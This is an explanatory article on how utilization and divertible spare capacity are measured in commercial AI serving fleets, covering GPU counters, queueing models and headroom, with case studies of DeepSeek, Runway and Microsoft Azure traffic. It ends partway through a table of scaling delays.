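# Utilization rates and spare capacity in commercial AI serving fleets

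## What it means for an AI serving fleet to be idle

A company that sells access to an AI model runs it on a serving fleet, which is all the accelerators (GPUs and similar chips) the company uses to run trained models for users. Some of these chips are idle at any given moment because customers send fewer requests at night than in the afternoon, operators buy enough hardware for the busiest hour, and a free chip is often in a different place from the request that needs one. The share of the fleet that the operator could give to other work without customers noticing slower answers is usually smaller than the share that is idle, and it can't be determined from a measurement of idle chips alone.

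Capacity planners care about idleness because spare hardware is expensive. *INFERENCE-FLEET-SIM* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines the planner's problem as finding how many GPUs, and of which type, an operator needs to handle a given rate of requests while even the slowest 1% get the start of their answer in time. It puts the rent on a fleet of 24 high-end GPUs at $315,000 to $1.47 million a year.

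The same questions matter for estimating how many extra AI instances could run on existing hardware. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, from the research institute Epoch AI, estimated that in 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s (a widely used NVIDIA data-centre GPU) for running models. Its median estimate was that these chips could support 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. *Compute Forecast*, part of the AI 2027 scenario exercise, projects that a leading company will run about a million copies of a superintelligent model on 6% of its compute by the end of 2027. The essay *Counting AGIs* collects older guesses, one of them as high as 100 million.

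These estimates depend on a utilization figure, but they define utilization differently. Epoch AI assumes 5% to 30%, meaning the share of the chips' peak arithmetic rate that serving achieves. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a personal blog's attempt at the same count, assumes 50% because a cloud service keeps half its capacity in reserve for peaks. The two figures measure different quantities, so a single fleet could match both.

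### How a fleet serves one request

Every request passes through two phases. In prefill, the GPU processes all the prompt's tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) in parallel and stores intermediate results for each token in its memory, in the KV cache. In decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time, and the GPU reads the KV cache and the model's weights again for each new token.

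Customers notice the phases separately. Time to first token (TTFT) covers any wait in a queue plus prefill. Time per output token (TPOT) measures how quickly the rest of the answer arrives. A latency target, or SLO, caps one or both, often at the 98th or 99th percentile of requests.

Decode takes up most of the running time. Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026), in *A Year in LLM Serving*, analysed 6.12 billion requests to one commercial platform and found that total duration grows with answer length, while time to first token (TTFT) grows with prompt length. Recasens, Agullo and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Memory Gap*, ran four fairly small models on an H100 with chat-sized prompts and answers, and found that decode accounted for at least 95% of the running time.

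Operators make decode more efficient by batching requests. The GPU reads the weights once and uses them to produce the next token for every request in the batch, and modern serving software lets requests join and leave between steps. But each request needs its own KV cache, so memory limits the batch size. By Chen and colleagues' accounting, an 80 GB A100 (the H100's predecessor) can hold 128 requests of 8,192 tokens each, or only 16 of 65,536 tokens. A larger batch also lengthens the gap between tokens for every request in it. The number of customers one GPU can serve therefore depends on its memory and the latency target, and the GPU may reach either limit with most of its arithmetic units unused.

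### Four measures of use

The **allocation ratio** is the share of a fleet's GPUs assigned to jobs, according to the scheduler's records, whether or not the jobs are using them. A GPU counts in full even if it holds a model that has received no requests for a day.

The **share of time active** is the fraction of time in which a GPU is running anything. NVIDIA's standard command-line tool reports it as "GPU utilization". A thread on the company's developer forum, *GPU utilization*, quotes the definition as the percentage of the sample period during which "one or more kernels was executing" (a kernel is a single program on the GPU). One small kernel that runs continuously therefore yields 100%, even if it uses only a small part of the chip.

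**Compute utilization** is how busy the chip's processing units are. NVIDIA calls these units streaming multiprocessors, or SMs, and several counters go by nearly the same name. NVIDIA's *Profiling*, the documentation for its data-centre monitoring software, defines SM activity as the fraction of time in which at least one warp (a bundle of threads) was active on an SM, averaged over all the SMs. Warps waiting for data from memory count as active. Tensor activity, a separate counter, covers only the units that multiply matrices. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues, 2026) uses a third counter, which tracks instruction throughput and which engineers also call SM utilization.

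The same GPU doing the same job can accurately be reported as 77% busy or 90% idle, depending on which counter is used. Recasens and colleagues ran Llama-2-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model, at the largest batch that fitted in memory. During decode, 77% of the streaming multiprocessors were active on average, the warps in flight came to 10% of the chip's maximum, and memory reads ran at 77% of their peak rate.

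The last measure is **throughput relative to the attainable maximum**. If T(B) is the number of tokens per second that a GPU produces with B requests in its batch, and L(B) is the resulting latency, the attainable maximum is the largest T(B) for which L(B) stays within the latency target. The measure is actual throughput divided by this maximum. Recasens and colleagues choose batch sizes this way, but also require T(B) / (B × T(1)) > ε, which excludes batches where throughput per request is too small a fraction of what a single request gets alone. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, applies the same idea to whole systems. Its AA-AgentPerf test replays coding-agent sessions to find the largest number of agents that a system can sustain while meeting targets for speed and time to first token.

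This measure comes closest of the four to answering both questions. It is also the hardest to obtain, because the operator has to benchmark each model on each type of chip, and the result changes whenever customers start sending longer prompts.

### Why a full GPU can show 5% compute utilization

Decode is usually limited by memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can move data from memory to its processing units, because it needs a lot of data but little arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the example of Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, running on a rack of 72 NVIDIA GB200 chips. The weights take up 500 GB and the rack can move 576 TB a second, so one pass over the weights takes about 0.87 milliseconds, whether the rack serves one customer or several hundred. A 1,000-token answer needs 1,000 passes, or 868 milliseconds. Over the whole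 answer, reading the KV caches adds about 0.5 milliseconds per customer (with prompts of 8,000 tokens), and the arithmetic takes at most 0.5 milliseconds per customer. With 100 customers, the rack needs 918 milliseconds to move data and about 50 to compute, so its compute utilization during decode is roughly 5%.

That rack has plenty of spare capacity, because each extra customer adds only half a millisecond. Another GPU can give much the same reading with no spare capacity at all. Recasens and colleagues filled an H100 with requests to OPT-1.3B, a small model, until the KV cache was 97% full, yet warps in flight averaged 8%. With the larger OPT-2.7B, going from 1 request to 256 raised throughput only about 34-fold, from 225 to 7,607 tokens per second. They traced the shortfall to attention, the step that reads the KV cache to generate each new token. Requests in a batch can share one read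 of the weights, but each has its own cache, so batching doesn't reduce the cache reads per request. At the largest batches, the attention step spent more than half its cycles waiting for data. *SLIM* (2026) reports the same pattern for Mistral-7B: at a batch size of 256, memory bandwidth was close to saturation while the matrix units stayed well below their peak.

Siavashi and colleagues found that the main matrix multiplications in decode, at batches of 1 to 8, used 7.9% of the H100's compute throughput and about 64% of its memory bandwidth. The same operations in prefill reached 92% of compute. At a batch of 32, one model's decode reading rose to 72%, but this overstated the useful work. The chip multiplies in blocks of 64 rows and decode fills one row per request, so half of each block was padding. Caching also affects the readings. When the GPU already held nearly all of a prompt in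 its cache, the reading for one prefill operation fell from about 97% to about 9%. An operator who introduces prompt caching may well see compute utilization drop while serving the same customers, because the GPUs have less work to do.

Power draw doesn't help much in identifying idle capacity either. *From Servers to Sites* (Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal, 2026) reports that decode draws 40% to 60% of a GPU's rated power and prefill draws 80% to 90%, so a fleet fully occupied with decode looks underused by this measure too.

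Bandwidth is not the whole story, and some of the exceptions cut the other way:

- Serving software can start the next batch's prefill while the current batch decodes, which puts the unused arithmetic to work. Epoch AI calculates that with this technique its example rack runs out of compute at about 870 concurrent customers, or at about 130 if prompts grow to 25,000 tokens.
- A single request may not saturate anything. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured one-request decode at 81% of peak bandwidth on the L4, a modest chip, and at only 27% on the H100.
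- Memory can simply fill up. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) points out that compute and bandwidth readings can both be low when capacity is the limit.
- Some of the slack on a full GPU is real. Recasens and colleagues found that with OPT-1.3B the GPU spent over a third of its time waiting for the server's CPU. Two copies of the model side by side, each with a smaller batch, produced 34% more than one copy at the largest batch. The two Llama models, at 7 and 13 billion parameters, left no memory for a second copy.

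So a GPU with a low compute reading may have room for hundreds more customers or for none. Estimates of how many AI instances the world's chips could run have started to reflect this. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page summarises an October 2026 report that starts from the supply of memory and estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million concurrent agents.

### A fleet of 100 GPUs

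Suppose an operator owns 100 GPUs. Of these, 90 are allocated to jobs and an average of 60 are active. Each active GPU delivers half the throughput it could reach within the latency target. The active GPUs are mostly decoding and show 8% on a compute counter.

| Measure | Calculation | In use | Apparently idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allocation ratio | 90 / 100 | 90% | 10% |
| Share of time active | 60 / 100 | 60% | 40% |
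| Throughput relative to attainable maximum | 60 × 0.5 / 100 | 30% | 70% |
| Compute utilization | 60 × 0.08 / 100 | 4.8% | 95% |

The operator can correctly say that 10%, 40% or 70% of the fleet is idle. The 70% includes 10 GPUs that nobody has claimed, 30 that jobs have claimed but are not using, and the equivalent of another 30 because half the capacity of the 60 that are running is lost. The 95% in the bottom row is a correct counter reading, but it doesn't measure how many more customers the fleet could serve.

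The reported utilization rate also depends on the denominator. Measuring only claimed GPUs gives 60 active out of 90, or 67%, while measuring only active GPUs gives 50% of attainable throughput.

An average also doesn't show how idle time is distributed. An average of 60 active GPUs in a fleet of 90 could mean that 60 run constantly and 30 never start, or that all 90 work two thirds of the time in bursts of a few seconds. The same ambiguity exists within a single chip. According to NVIDIA's documentation, an SM activity of 20% can mean that a fifth of the SMs work all the time or that all of them work a fifth of the time. The difference matters to anyone hoping to borrow the hardware, because 30 GPUs that are free all night can run a long job, while gaps of a few seconds scattered over 90 GPUs are much harder to use.

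### Idle capacity and divertible capacity

Idleness in a serving fleet has four main causes. Demand follows a daily cycle, so a fleet large enough for afternoon demand has spare chips at night. Operators also keep headroom, capacity left free so that a burst of requests does not push response times past the target. They keep extra GPUs to cover breakdowns, and Chen and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of 5%. The fourth cause is scheduling losses, free GPUs that no waiting job can use because they are in the wrong region, hold the wrong model or come in too small a group.

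Divertible capacity is the idle capacity that an operator can give to other work while still meeting customers' latency targets. How much is divertible depends largely on why it is idle. Capacity that is idle at night is predictable and stays free for hours. Headroom and redundancy are reserved for emergencies, so the operator can lend them only to work it can stop at once (stopping low-priority work to take back its GPU is called preemption). Only jobs that fit the gaps can use capacity lost to scheduling.

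A fleet can even be mostly idle and have no capacity to divert. Chen and colleagues simulated 24 H100s that served coding agents at about 30% utilization, the same level as the toy fleet. The design was adequate according to a standard queueing formula, but in the simulation the slowest 1% of requests waited at least 1,052 milliseconds for their first token, against a target of 1,000. Some agent requests ran for 300 seconds and held their places in the KV cache throughout, while other requests queued behind them. Adding one GPU and moving the long requests to a separate pool reduced the 1,052 milliseconds to 17 for short requests and 147 for long ones.

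The miss is narrow, and it comes from a simulation with invented agent traffic and hand-calibrated chip speeds. It also depends on routing. Elsewhere in the same paper, 25 GPUs in two pools comfortably met the target, at 292 milliseconds, when requests went to either pool at random. The result is weak evidence about real fleets, but it is enough to show that "70% idle" does not imply "70% available".

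The toy fleet shows how far apart the two numbers can be. Its customers need the equivalent of 30 fully loaded GPUs. Chen and colleagues plan for no more than 85% load, which raises the need to 36, and the 5% allowance for repairs raises it to 38. In an average hour, the operator could therefore lend out 62 GPUs, provided it can fit all the traffic onto whichever 38 it keeps. If the fleet serves 80 different models, and each has to sit ready on at least one GPU of its own, the operator can lend 20 at most. If the fleet serves only one model, but demand can double faster than the operator can recall the GPUs it has lent, it has to keep 75 and can lend 25.

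## DeepSeek and Runway: lending night-time GPUs to research

Two companies have described lending GPUs from their production serving fleets to their own researchers: DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, and Runway, an American company that sells video-generation models. Demand at both companies rises and falls once a day, and they lend the GPUs that customers don't need at quiet times. DeepSeek published quantities for a single day, while Runway explained its method in detail but published almost no quantities.

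### One day at DeepSeek

The figures come from DeepSeek's *open infra index* (2025), a public repository where the company documented parts of its serving system over one week. The last entry describes how DeepSeek served its general model, V3, and its reasoning model, R1. Atlas Cloud's repost of that entry, *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, gives statistics for the 24 hours from noon on 27 February 2025, Beijing time. Together, the two models occupied 278 nodes at the peak and 226.75 on average. Each node holds eight H800s (a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for the Chinese market), so the peak was 2,224 GPUs and the average was 1,814.

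DeepSeek's serving fleet therefore averaged 82% of its 278-node peak, a peak-to-average ratio of 1.23. Keeping all 278 nodes on serving all day would have used an average of 51.25 more nodes, or 1,230 node-hours (9,840 GPU-hours) over 24 hours. That equals 410 GPUs around the clock, or 1,230 GPUs for an eight-hour night.

DeepSeek runs inference on all the nodes when daytime load is high, then uses fewer at night and gives the rest to research and training. The 18% is capacity the company diverted, which makes it better evidence than a measurement of idle chips. It is a share of the peak serving allocation, not of all the GPUs DeepSeek owned.

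The peak and average node counts don't show how far usage fell at night. Serving on 278 nodes for eighteen hours and 73 for the other six would give the same average as serving on 278 for twelve hours and 175.5 for the other twelve. Researchers would get the same number of GPU-hours either way, but the first pattern would free 205 nodes for six hours, while the second would free about half as many for twelve.

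The 82% counts claimed nodes, including whatever headroom DeepSeek kept, so customers' actual load was lower than the node count at every hour. The throughput figures don't fill this gap, although they look as if they might. DeepSeek reported 73,700 input tokens per second per node in prefill and 14,800 output tokens per second per node in decode. The service read 608 billion input tokens that day and wrote 168 billion. Dividing each total by 86,400 seconds and then by the matching rate gives 95.5 nodes for prefill and 131.4 for decode, or 226.9 together, almost exactly the average node count. So the rates are plain averages over all the nodes in use, busy or not, and they give no indication of how much more each node could have handled within a latency target. (The same arithmetic settles a discrepancy between copies: DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025)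 gives them as rates per GPU, which would imply a fleet of only 28 nodes.)

The design of DeepSeek's models is a reason to serve night-time traffic on fewer GPUs. V3 and R1 divide much of each layer into 256 "experts", smaller networks of which only 8 process any given token. Each expert therefore processes about one token in 32, and DeepSeek needs very large batches to keep them all supplied. It assembles these batches by spreading the experts over many GPUs that work as one unit, with 4 nodes in a prefill unit and 18 in a decode unit. If light night-time traffic were spread over all the daytime units, every expert would have a small batch. DeepSeek can avoid this by closing some units and filling the others, but this frees capacity only in whole units. One decode unit is 144 GPUs, or 6% of the peak fleet.

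News coverage, such as ThePrint's *China’s DeepSeek claims theoretical cost-profit ratio of 545% per day*, concentrated on the profit claim. That ratio depends on the lending. DeepSeek put its costs at $87,072 for the day, which is 1,814 GPUs for 24 hours at an assumed $2 an hour. If serving had paid for its peak allocation all day, the cost would have been $106,752, about 23% more, and the ratio would have fallen to 426%. (The revenue side is hypothetical in any case, since it prices every token at R1's rates and many users paid nothing.)

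All of this describes one Thursday-to-Friday stretch, a little over a month after R1's release. It includes no weekend, and weekends may well be quieter, since DeepSeek has begun to bill them at off-peak rates, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek applies off-peak API pricing on weekends, slashing bills by half*. The repository lists no newer fleet statistics. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a later model family, describes research work that could run on borrowed GPUs. In reinforcement learning a model generates large numbers of trial answers, and DeepSeek runs this step on a service that tolerates preemption. The service logs each answer token by token, so an interrupted answer can continue without generating those tokens again. If a preempted task was using a sandbox (an isolated computer in which the model runs commands), DeepSeek keeps the sandbox and replays the recorded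 results when the task resumes. Much less work is therefore lost when a borrowed GPU is stopped at short notice, but this doesn't prove that the night-time lending continued, since an operator might want preemption for many reasons.

An 82% average is close to the 75% that *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) assumes, with load following a sine wave between 50% and 100% of capacity. On that assumption, leaving nodes running through the quiet hours adds only 8% to the energy per unit of work, because a node draws 2.7 kW when idle and 11.3 kW at its peak. The hardware cost is much larger, because the operator has to own a third more nodes than a flat load would require. Switching idle nodes off would therefore save little compared with using them for other work.

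### Runway's daily wave

Dorsey and Kafonek (2026), who work on Runway's platform team, describe a steeper cycle in *Borrowing the Night*. They report that demand peaks at around 9am US Eastern time and is lowest at around 8pm, when it can be less than half the peak. Runway has customers all over the world, but their requests concentrate in North American working hours. The peak also falls in mid-afternoon in western Europe, so the overlap between the two regions may contribute to it.

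If demand followed a smooth wave that fell to half its peak, the average would be 75% of the peak, and a fleet that matched demand perfectly could lend out 25% of its GPU-hours. Runway can't match demand perfectly because it needs some GPUs beyond the average load to keep waits short, and because moving a node between serving and research takes 20 to 60 minutes.

The first of these is a problem in queueing theory, which the Danish mathematician Agner Krarup Erlang began in 1909 by working out how many circuits a telephone exchange needed. The theory suits Runway's service particularly well because a worker producing a video is occupied until the video is finished, much like a telephone line during a call.

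### How much headroom a queue needs

Suppose 20 requests arrive each second and each occupies a GPU for 5 seconds. On average, 100 GPUs will be busy, even if the operator owns more. This figure, the arrival rate multiplied by the mean service time, is the **offered load**. If a is the offered load and c is the number of GPUs, the average utilization is ρ = a/c.

An operator with exactly 100 GPUs would have an ever-growing queue. In some seconds fewer requests arrive than the GPUs could serve, and the lost time can't make up for the seconds in which more arrive. Erlang's formula for this situation, now known as **Erlang C**, gives the probability that a request finds every GPU busy and has to wait:

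P(wait) = A / (S + A)

Here A = (aᶜ / c!) × c / (c − a), and S is the sum of aᵏ / k! for every k from 0 to c − 1. Each term of S corresponds to a state in which k GPUs are busy and at least one is free, and A covers all the states in which none is free. If s is the mean service time, the mean wait over all requests is

P(wait) × s / (c − a)

and the probability of waiting longer than a time t is P(wait) × e^(−(c − a)t/s). The model assumes that requests arrive independently of one another at a steady average rate (a Poisson process), that service times follow an exponential distribution, and that identical servers share one queue.

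The denominator c − a is the number of spare GPUs, not the spare percentage. At 95% load, a single GPU has 0.05 of a GPU to spare and a group of 100 has five, so the group can clear the same queue a hundred times faster.

Dorsey and Kafonek overlook this in their introduction to the theory. They write that the expected wait is roughly 10 service times at 90% utilization, 20 at 95% and 50 at 98%, and they advise staying to the left of a "cliff" at about 85%. Those figures are correct for one server if the wait includes the request's own service (without it, they are 9, 19 and 49). For larger pools they are far too high:

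| GPUs, all at 95% load | Requests that wait | Mean wait, in service times | Wait at the 98th percentile, in service times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 19 | 77 |
| 10 | 83% | 1.7 | 7.4 |
| 100 | 51% | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| 1,000 | 7% | 0.001 | 0.02 |

If a video takes a minute to generate, customers of a 100-GPU pool at 95% load wait about six seconds on average, and 98% of them wait less than 40 seconds.

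The argument is right except for an error near the end. When every GPU is busy, a queue of n + 1 requests is ρ times as likely as a queue of n, so the mean backlog is ρ / (1 − ρ), or 19 requests at 95% load, for any number of GPUs. But 100 GPUs clear 19 requests in about a fifth of a service time, while one GPU needs 19 service times. With 100 GPUs, all of them are busy only about half the time, which reduces the mean wait to a tenth of a service time.

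**Square-root staffing** is a shortcut that gets the effect of size right. The operator provides

c = a + β√a

The safety factor β is the number of standard deviations of random variation that the spare GPUs can absorb. The square root appears because, under the Poisson assumption and with plenty of servers, the number of requests in progress at any moment follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean.

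With a safety factor of 2, an offered load of 100 GPUs needs 120, which are 83% busy on average. An offered load of 10,000 needs 10,200, which are 98% busy. In both cases, about 3% of requests have to wait. A load of 4 GPUs needs 8, which are only 50% busy. Dorsey and Kafonek present the same rule a few paragraphs after the 20-service-times claim, and estimate that a pool of 4 GPUs is safe at about 70% utilization and a pool of 400 above 95%. These estimates correspond to a safety factor of around 1 or lower, so more requests would wait, but they also contradict the idea that waits rise sharply at 85% utilization in pools of any size. An operator with a load of 850 GPUs would need 1,000 to stay at 85% utilization, but only 909 with a safety factor of 2.

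A larger fleet needs proportionally less spare capacity only when its GPUs serve one queue. A GPU that holds one model can't immediately serve requests for another, so an operator with several models has several small pools. If ten models each have an offered load of 10 GPUs, each needs 17, or 170 in total, compared with 120 if they could share one pool. Some of a large fleet's spare capacity therefore comes from offering many products, even if the company's total traffic is quite smooth.

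### The controller, step by step

Runway's controller, deckard, sets how many workers each model has and how many physical nodes belong to the production clusters. Changing the number of nodes is slow because Runway keeps research and production in separate clusters, so a node has to drain, shut down and restart on the other side. With a single shared cluster, a transfer would be only a scheduling decision, but Dorsey and Kafonek want to prevent a runaway research job from taking down the customer-facing service and to test new drivers and network software without exposing production to them.

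Because transfers are slow, the controller works from a timetable. It divides the week into five windows: weekday day, weekday peak (8:30am to 12:30pm), weekday night, weekend day and weekend night. It calculates a fixed allocation for each window.

1. It fetches the number of requests that arrived in each minute of the last seven days, for every model's queue, and picks out the minutes that belong to the window.
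2. It finds the model in most urgent need, meaning the one with the largest backlog or the worst 98th-percentile wait relative to its target, and gives it one more GPU's worth of workers. Then it recalculates and repeats.
3. It checks the result in a simulation that replays the recorded arrivals with several random seeds and keeps the worst outcome. The simulation includes something that Erlang C leaves out, namely that priority requests jump the queue. The loop ends when every model meets its target at the 98th percentile.
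4. It writes the allocation to a file that engineers can review before an automated system applies it.

Runway can also scale the forecast up by, say, 10% ahead of a known event, or set a single model's expected demand by hand. It did this before timed launches such as its weekend film competition. An optional setting assigns any leftover reserved GPUs to the models with the thinnest margins, so those GPUs stay in production instead of going to research.

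The second step, which Dorsey and Kafonek call marginal gain, differs a lot from giving every model the same percentage of headroom. For example, one model might have 10 GPUs and another 100, both at 95% load. By the Erlang formulas, one more GPU would cut the 98th-percentile wait from 7.4 service times to 2.2 for the 10-GPU model, but only from 0.65 to 0.51 for the 100-GPU model. Marginal gain therefore gives the GPU to the 10-GPU model, whereas proportional scaling would give the 100-GPU model ten GPUs for every one it gave the other.

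This also explains their boldest claim, "There is no tradeoff", by which they mean that Runway now runs fewer GPUs in production and its users wait less. If traffic and the speed of the models stay the same, this is possible only if the fleet was badly balanced before. Suppose the smaller model started with 10 GPUs and the larger one, whose load is 95, with 120. Moving to 15 and 110 releases five GPUs. The smaller model's 98th-percentile wait drops from 7.4 service times to 0.23, while the larger model's rises from zero to 0.10, which most users would never notice. This gain is available only once, because when every queue is near its target, each further GPU lent to research lengthens waits.

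Dorsey and Kafonek don't say how many GPU-hours research gained or how much the waits shortened. They describe a night when a whole block of machines moved from production to research, and they say that the fixed windows have captured most of the available savings. That would be surprising if demand followed a smooth curve. If demand swings smoothly between 100 and 50 GPUs over the day, and the operator uses two twelve-hour windows, each window needs enough GPUs for its own peak. That takes 100 GPUs by day and 75 by night, which releases 12.5% of the GPU-hours, half of what matching demand exactly would release. Fixed windows work better when demand has a sharp morning peak and a long flat night, and Runway's separate peak window suggests that its demand is somewhat like this.

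A node lent for twelve hours loses between 6% and 17% of that time to transfers, which take 20 to 60 minutes each way.

On the research side, Runway marks the nodes that can move and treats everything that runs on them as preemptible. Kueue, a job-queueing system for clusters, places jobs from a shared queue on these nodes first. Each team's guaranteed quota stays on a fixed set of nodes that the controller never moves. Before the morning peak, Runway evicts the jobs on the borrowed nodes, by force if necessary, and Kueue puts them back in the queue. Interrupted jobs will lose little work if they save their progress often, but considerably more if they don't. Large training runs that need a fixed set of GPUs for weeks can't make much use of this capacity.

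### Bursts that arrive together

No operator should plan on running a very large fleet at the 98% utilization that square-root staffing suggests is possible. The formula assumes that requests are independent, but in practice many have a common cause. A product launch or an outage elsewhere sends thousands of people to the same model within minutes. Software retries requests that get no answer, and one customer's agent can start dozens of requests at once. Fluctuations with a common cause don't cancel out as a fleet grows, the way independent ones partly do.

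Dorsey and Kafonek give an example that shows the difference, although they use it for another purpose. In a pool of 100 GPUs, each GPU serves one request per second, and 95 requests arrive per second. For two minutes the arrival rate rises to 110. The queue grows by 10 requests a second to 1,200, then shrinks by only 5 a second, so recovery takes four minutes. At the peak, a new request waits 12 seconds, or 12 service times, while Erlang C gives a mean wait of 0.1 service times for the same pool. If arrivals were really Poisson, such a burst would essentially never happen. Two minutes at 95 a second would bring 11,400 requests on average, with a standard deviation of about 107. The burst brings 13,200, which is nearly 17 standard deviations more.

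How much this matters depends partly on how the operator measures its target. The burst and the recovery affect around 36,000 requests, or 0.4% of a day's total. That is too few to make the operator miss a 98th-percentile target measured over the whole day, but enough to make it miss one measured over an hour.

A small extension of the formula shows what common causes do to a large fleet. Suppose that the actual request rate differs from the forecast by a random percentage with standard deviation v, and that each deviation lasts longer than a typical request. The variance of the load is then a + (va)² instead of a, and the operator needs

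c = a + β√(a + v²a²)

GPUs. With a safety factor of 2, this gives the following requirements:

| Offered load | Forecast exact | Forecast off by 5% | Forecast off by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 GPUs | 120 (83% busy) | 123 (81%) | 129 (78%) |
| 10,000 GPUs | 10,200 (98% busy) | 11,020 (91%) | 12,010 (83%) |

Forecast errors barely change the headroom the small pool needs, because random variation already requires a fifth more GPUs. In the large pool, forecast errors determine the headroom. Once the v²a² term dominates, headroom is close to a fixed percentage of load, about βv, and further growth no longer reduces that percentage. Square-root staffing rules out a flat percentage for independent arrivals, but forecast errors justify one for large fleets.

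DeepSeek's service in February 2025 was well into this range. It generated 168 billion tokens in a day, at an average speed of 20 to 22 tokens a second. If that is the speed of each answer, around 93,000 answers were in progress at a typical moment. A safety factor of 2 against independent variation would add capacity for about 600 more, or less than 1%. Nearly all the headroom in its node counts must therefore have had other causes, such as shared surges, failures, rounding up to units of 4 or 18 nodes, and caution.

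Erlang's model fits language models less well than it fits video generation. Because requests share a GPU in batches, a modest overload first lengthens the gaps between tokens and only later creates a queue. *From Tokens to Energy Flexibility* (2026) directly tested how much headroom such a system needs. The researchers ran two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model, each on its own A100. Together, the copies could deliver 475 output tokens per second within limits of 2.5 seconds to the first token and 50 milliseconds per token after that. The researchers then replayed the second-by-second pattern of three 15-minute stretches of BurstGPT, a trace of real requests, at different average loads. The results supported an average load of 90% of the maximum, leaving 10% as headroom.

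Two GPUs and 45 minutes of traffic are a small basis for a general rule, and the method leaves out one of the main difficulties, predicting demand. The researchers rescaled each stretch of traffic to a chosen average, so the operator in their test always knows the exact average load for the next 15 minutes. The 10% covers ups and downs within that time, but not a morning busier than last week's or a failed machine. Runway's simulation relies on arrivals counted by the minute, so it can't show how they bunched within each one. That is probably harmless when a customer is waiting for a video, but less so when the target is a first word within a second or two. Microsoft's measurements, in the next section, show how uneven traffic can be from one second to the next.

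Runway can't recall its loaned GPUs fast enough to use them as headroom. If the burst in the 100-GPU example had lasted until nodes returned from the research cluster, the queue would hold 12,000 requests after 20 minutes, and a new arrival would wait two minutes for a job that takes one second. After an hour, the wait would be six minutes. The reserve for unexpected bursts therefore has to stay in production all night.

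## Microsoft: bursts, regions and spare capacity for failures

Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, publishes logs, known as traces, of the requests its language models receive. The *Azure LLM inference trace 2024* is a sample from several services over 10 to 19 May 2024, and an earlier release dates from November 2023. The traces give the number of tokens in each request and answer. They measure demand, so they can show how much capacity a fleet would have needed at each moment, but not how much Microsoft had.

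### Peak minutes and peak seconds

Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ROSE*, a paper about running training work on serving GPUs, plotted 24 hours of a Microsoft trace that they credit to the study behind the 2024 release. The busiest minute had 1.7 times the average request rate for the day. They also picked out three five-minute windows and compared the busiest second in each with the average for that window. An operator with a fixed number of GPUs, just enough for the peak, uses on average one divided by the peak-to-average ratio:

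| Peak | Average it is compared with | Ratio | Average use if capacity equals the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busiest minute | Whole day | 1.7 | 59% |
| Busiest second, window A | Five minutes | 4.22 | 24% |
| Busiest second, window B | Five minutes | 1.58 | 63% |
| Busiest second, window C | Five minutes | 1.73 | 58% |

The per-second ratios compare each window's busiest second with that window's average, not the day's. No window's average rate can exceed that of the day's busiest minute, which was 1.7 times the day's average, so window A's busiest second was at most 4.22 × 1.7, or 7.2, times the day's average. A fleet with just enough capacity for that rate would average 14% utilization over the day. If window A fell in an hour with half the day's average traffic, its busiest second reached only 2.1 times the day's average.

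Quiet periods also produce high peak-to-average ratios by chance. If requests arrive independently at an average of one per second, about one second in 300 has five or more, so almost any five-minute window will contain a second at four or five times the average. At an average of 100 requests per second, the busiest second would typically be only about 1.3 times the average. A trace that samples a fraction of the traffic will therefore tend to look burstier than the full traffic.

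An operator can let requests queue briefly during a burst, which reduces the capacity it needs. Suppose a fleet can start C times the average number of requests per second, and the arrival rate jumps to 4.22 times the average for one second, then returns to normal. The last request to arrive in that second waits (4.22 − C) / C seconds. If C is 1.7, that request waits 1.5 seconds, and the queue clears 3.6 seconds after the burst ends. If the latency target leaves one second for queueing, the fleet needs capacity for 2.11 times the average rate, which means 47% average use. If it leaves half a second, the fleet needs capacity for 2.81 times the average, and average use falls to 36%. If the operator allows no queueing, the fleet needs capacity for the full 4.22 times the average.

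Gao and colleagues also replayed a different production trace on eight H800s running an 8-billion-parameter model. They measured 18.9% SM utilization and 14.3% memory utilization, and concluded that fleets built for peak traffic have a lot of spare capacity. That may be true, but these measurements are weak evidence for it because the researchers chose how many GPUs to spread the traffic over, and both figures would have been higher with four.

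Newer data cover coding agents, which call a model many times to complete one task. In *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) analysed 761 million model calls that GitHub Copilot's agent made for 3.2 million users in the first week of June 2026. Volume fell at night and at weekends, and in the daytime it reached 4 to 5 times its level in the first hour of the week. That hour was evidently quiet, so the figure is close to a peak-to-trough ratio. If volume followed a smooth wave between 1 and 4.5, the average would be 2.75 and the peak 1.64 times the average, close to the 1.7 in the older trace. All the data come from US regions, in three time zones at most, and a worldwide service might have a flatter curve.

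Weekends free less capacity than one would expect from the number of sessions, because each session uses more prompt tokens. Copilot sessions used 1.9 to 2.4 million prompt tokens each at the weekend and 1.2 to 1.7 million on weekdays. At those rates, a Saturday with half as many sessions as a weekday would still have about three quarters of the prompt tokens.

### Why scaling is slow

If an operator could add GPUs instantly, it would need almost no headroom. In practice it has to obtain a machine, load the model's weights into GPU memory and initialize the serving software, and then update the load balancers that send requests to the new copy. Jaiswal, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Serving Models, Fast and Slow*, give typical delays for a large cloud provider:

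| Action | Delay |
|---|---|
| Take back a running copy of the same model from an outside customer | about 1 minute |
| Load a model whose weights are stored in the same region | about 10 minutes |
| Load a model whose weights have to come from another region | about 2 hours |

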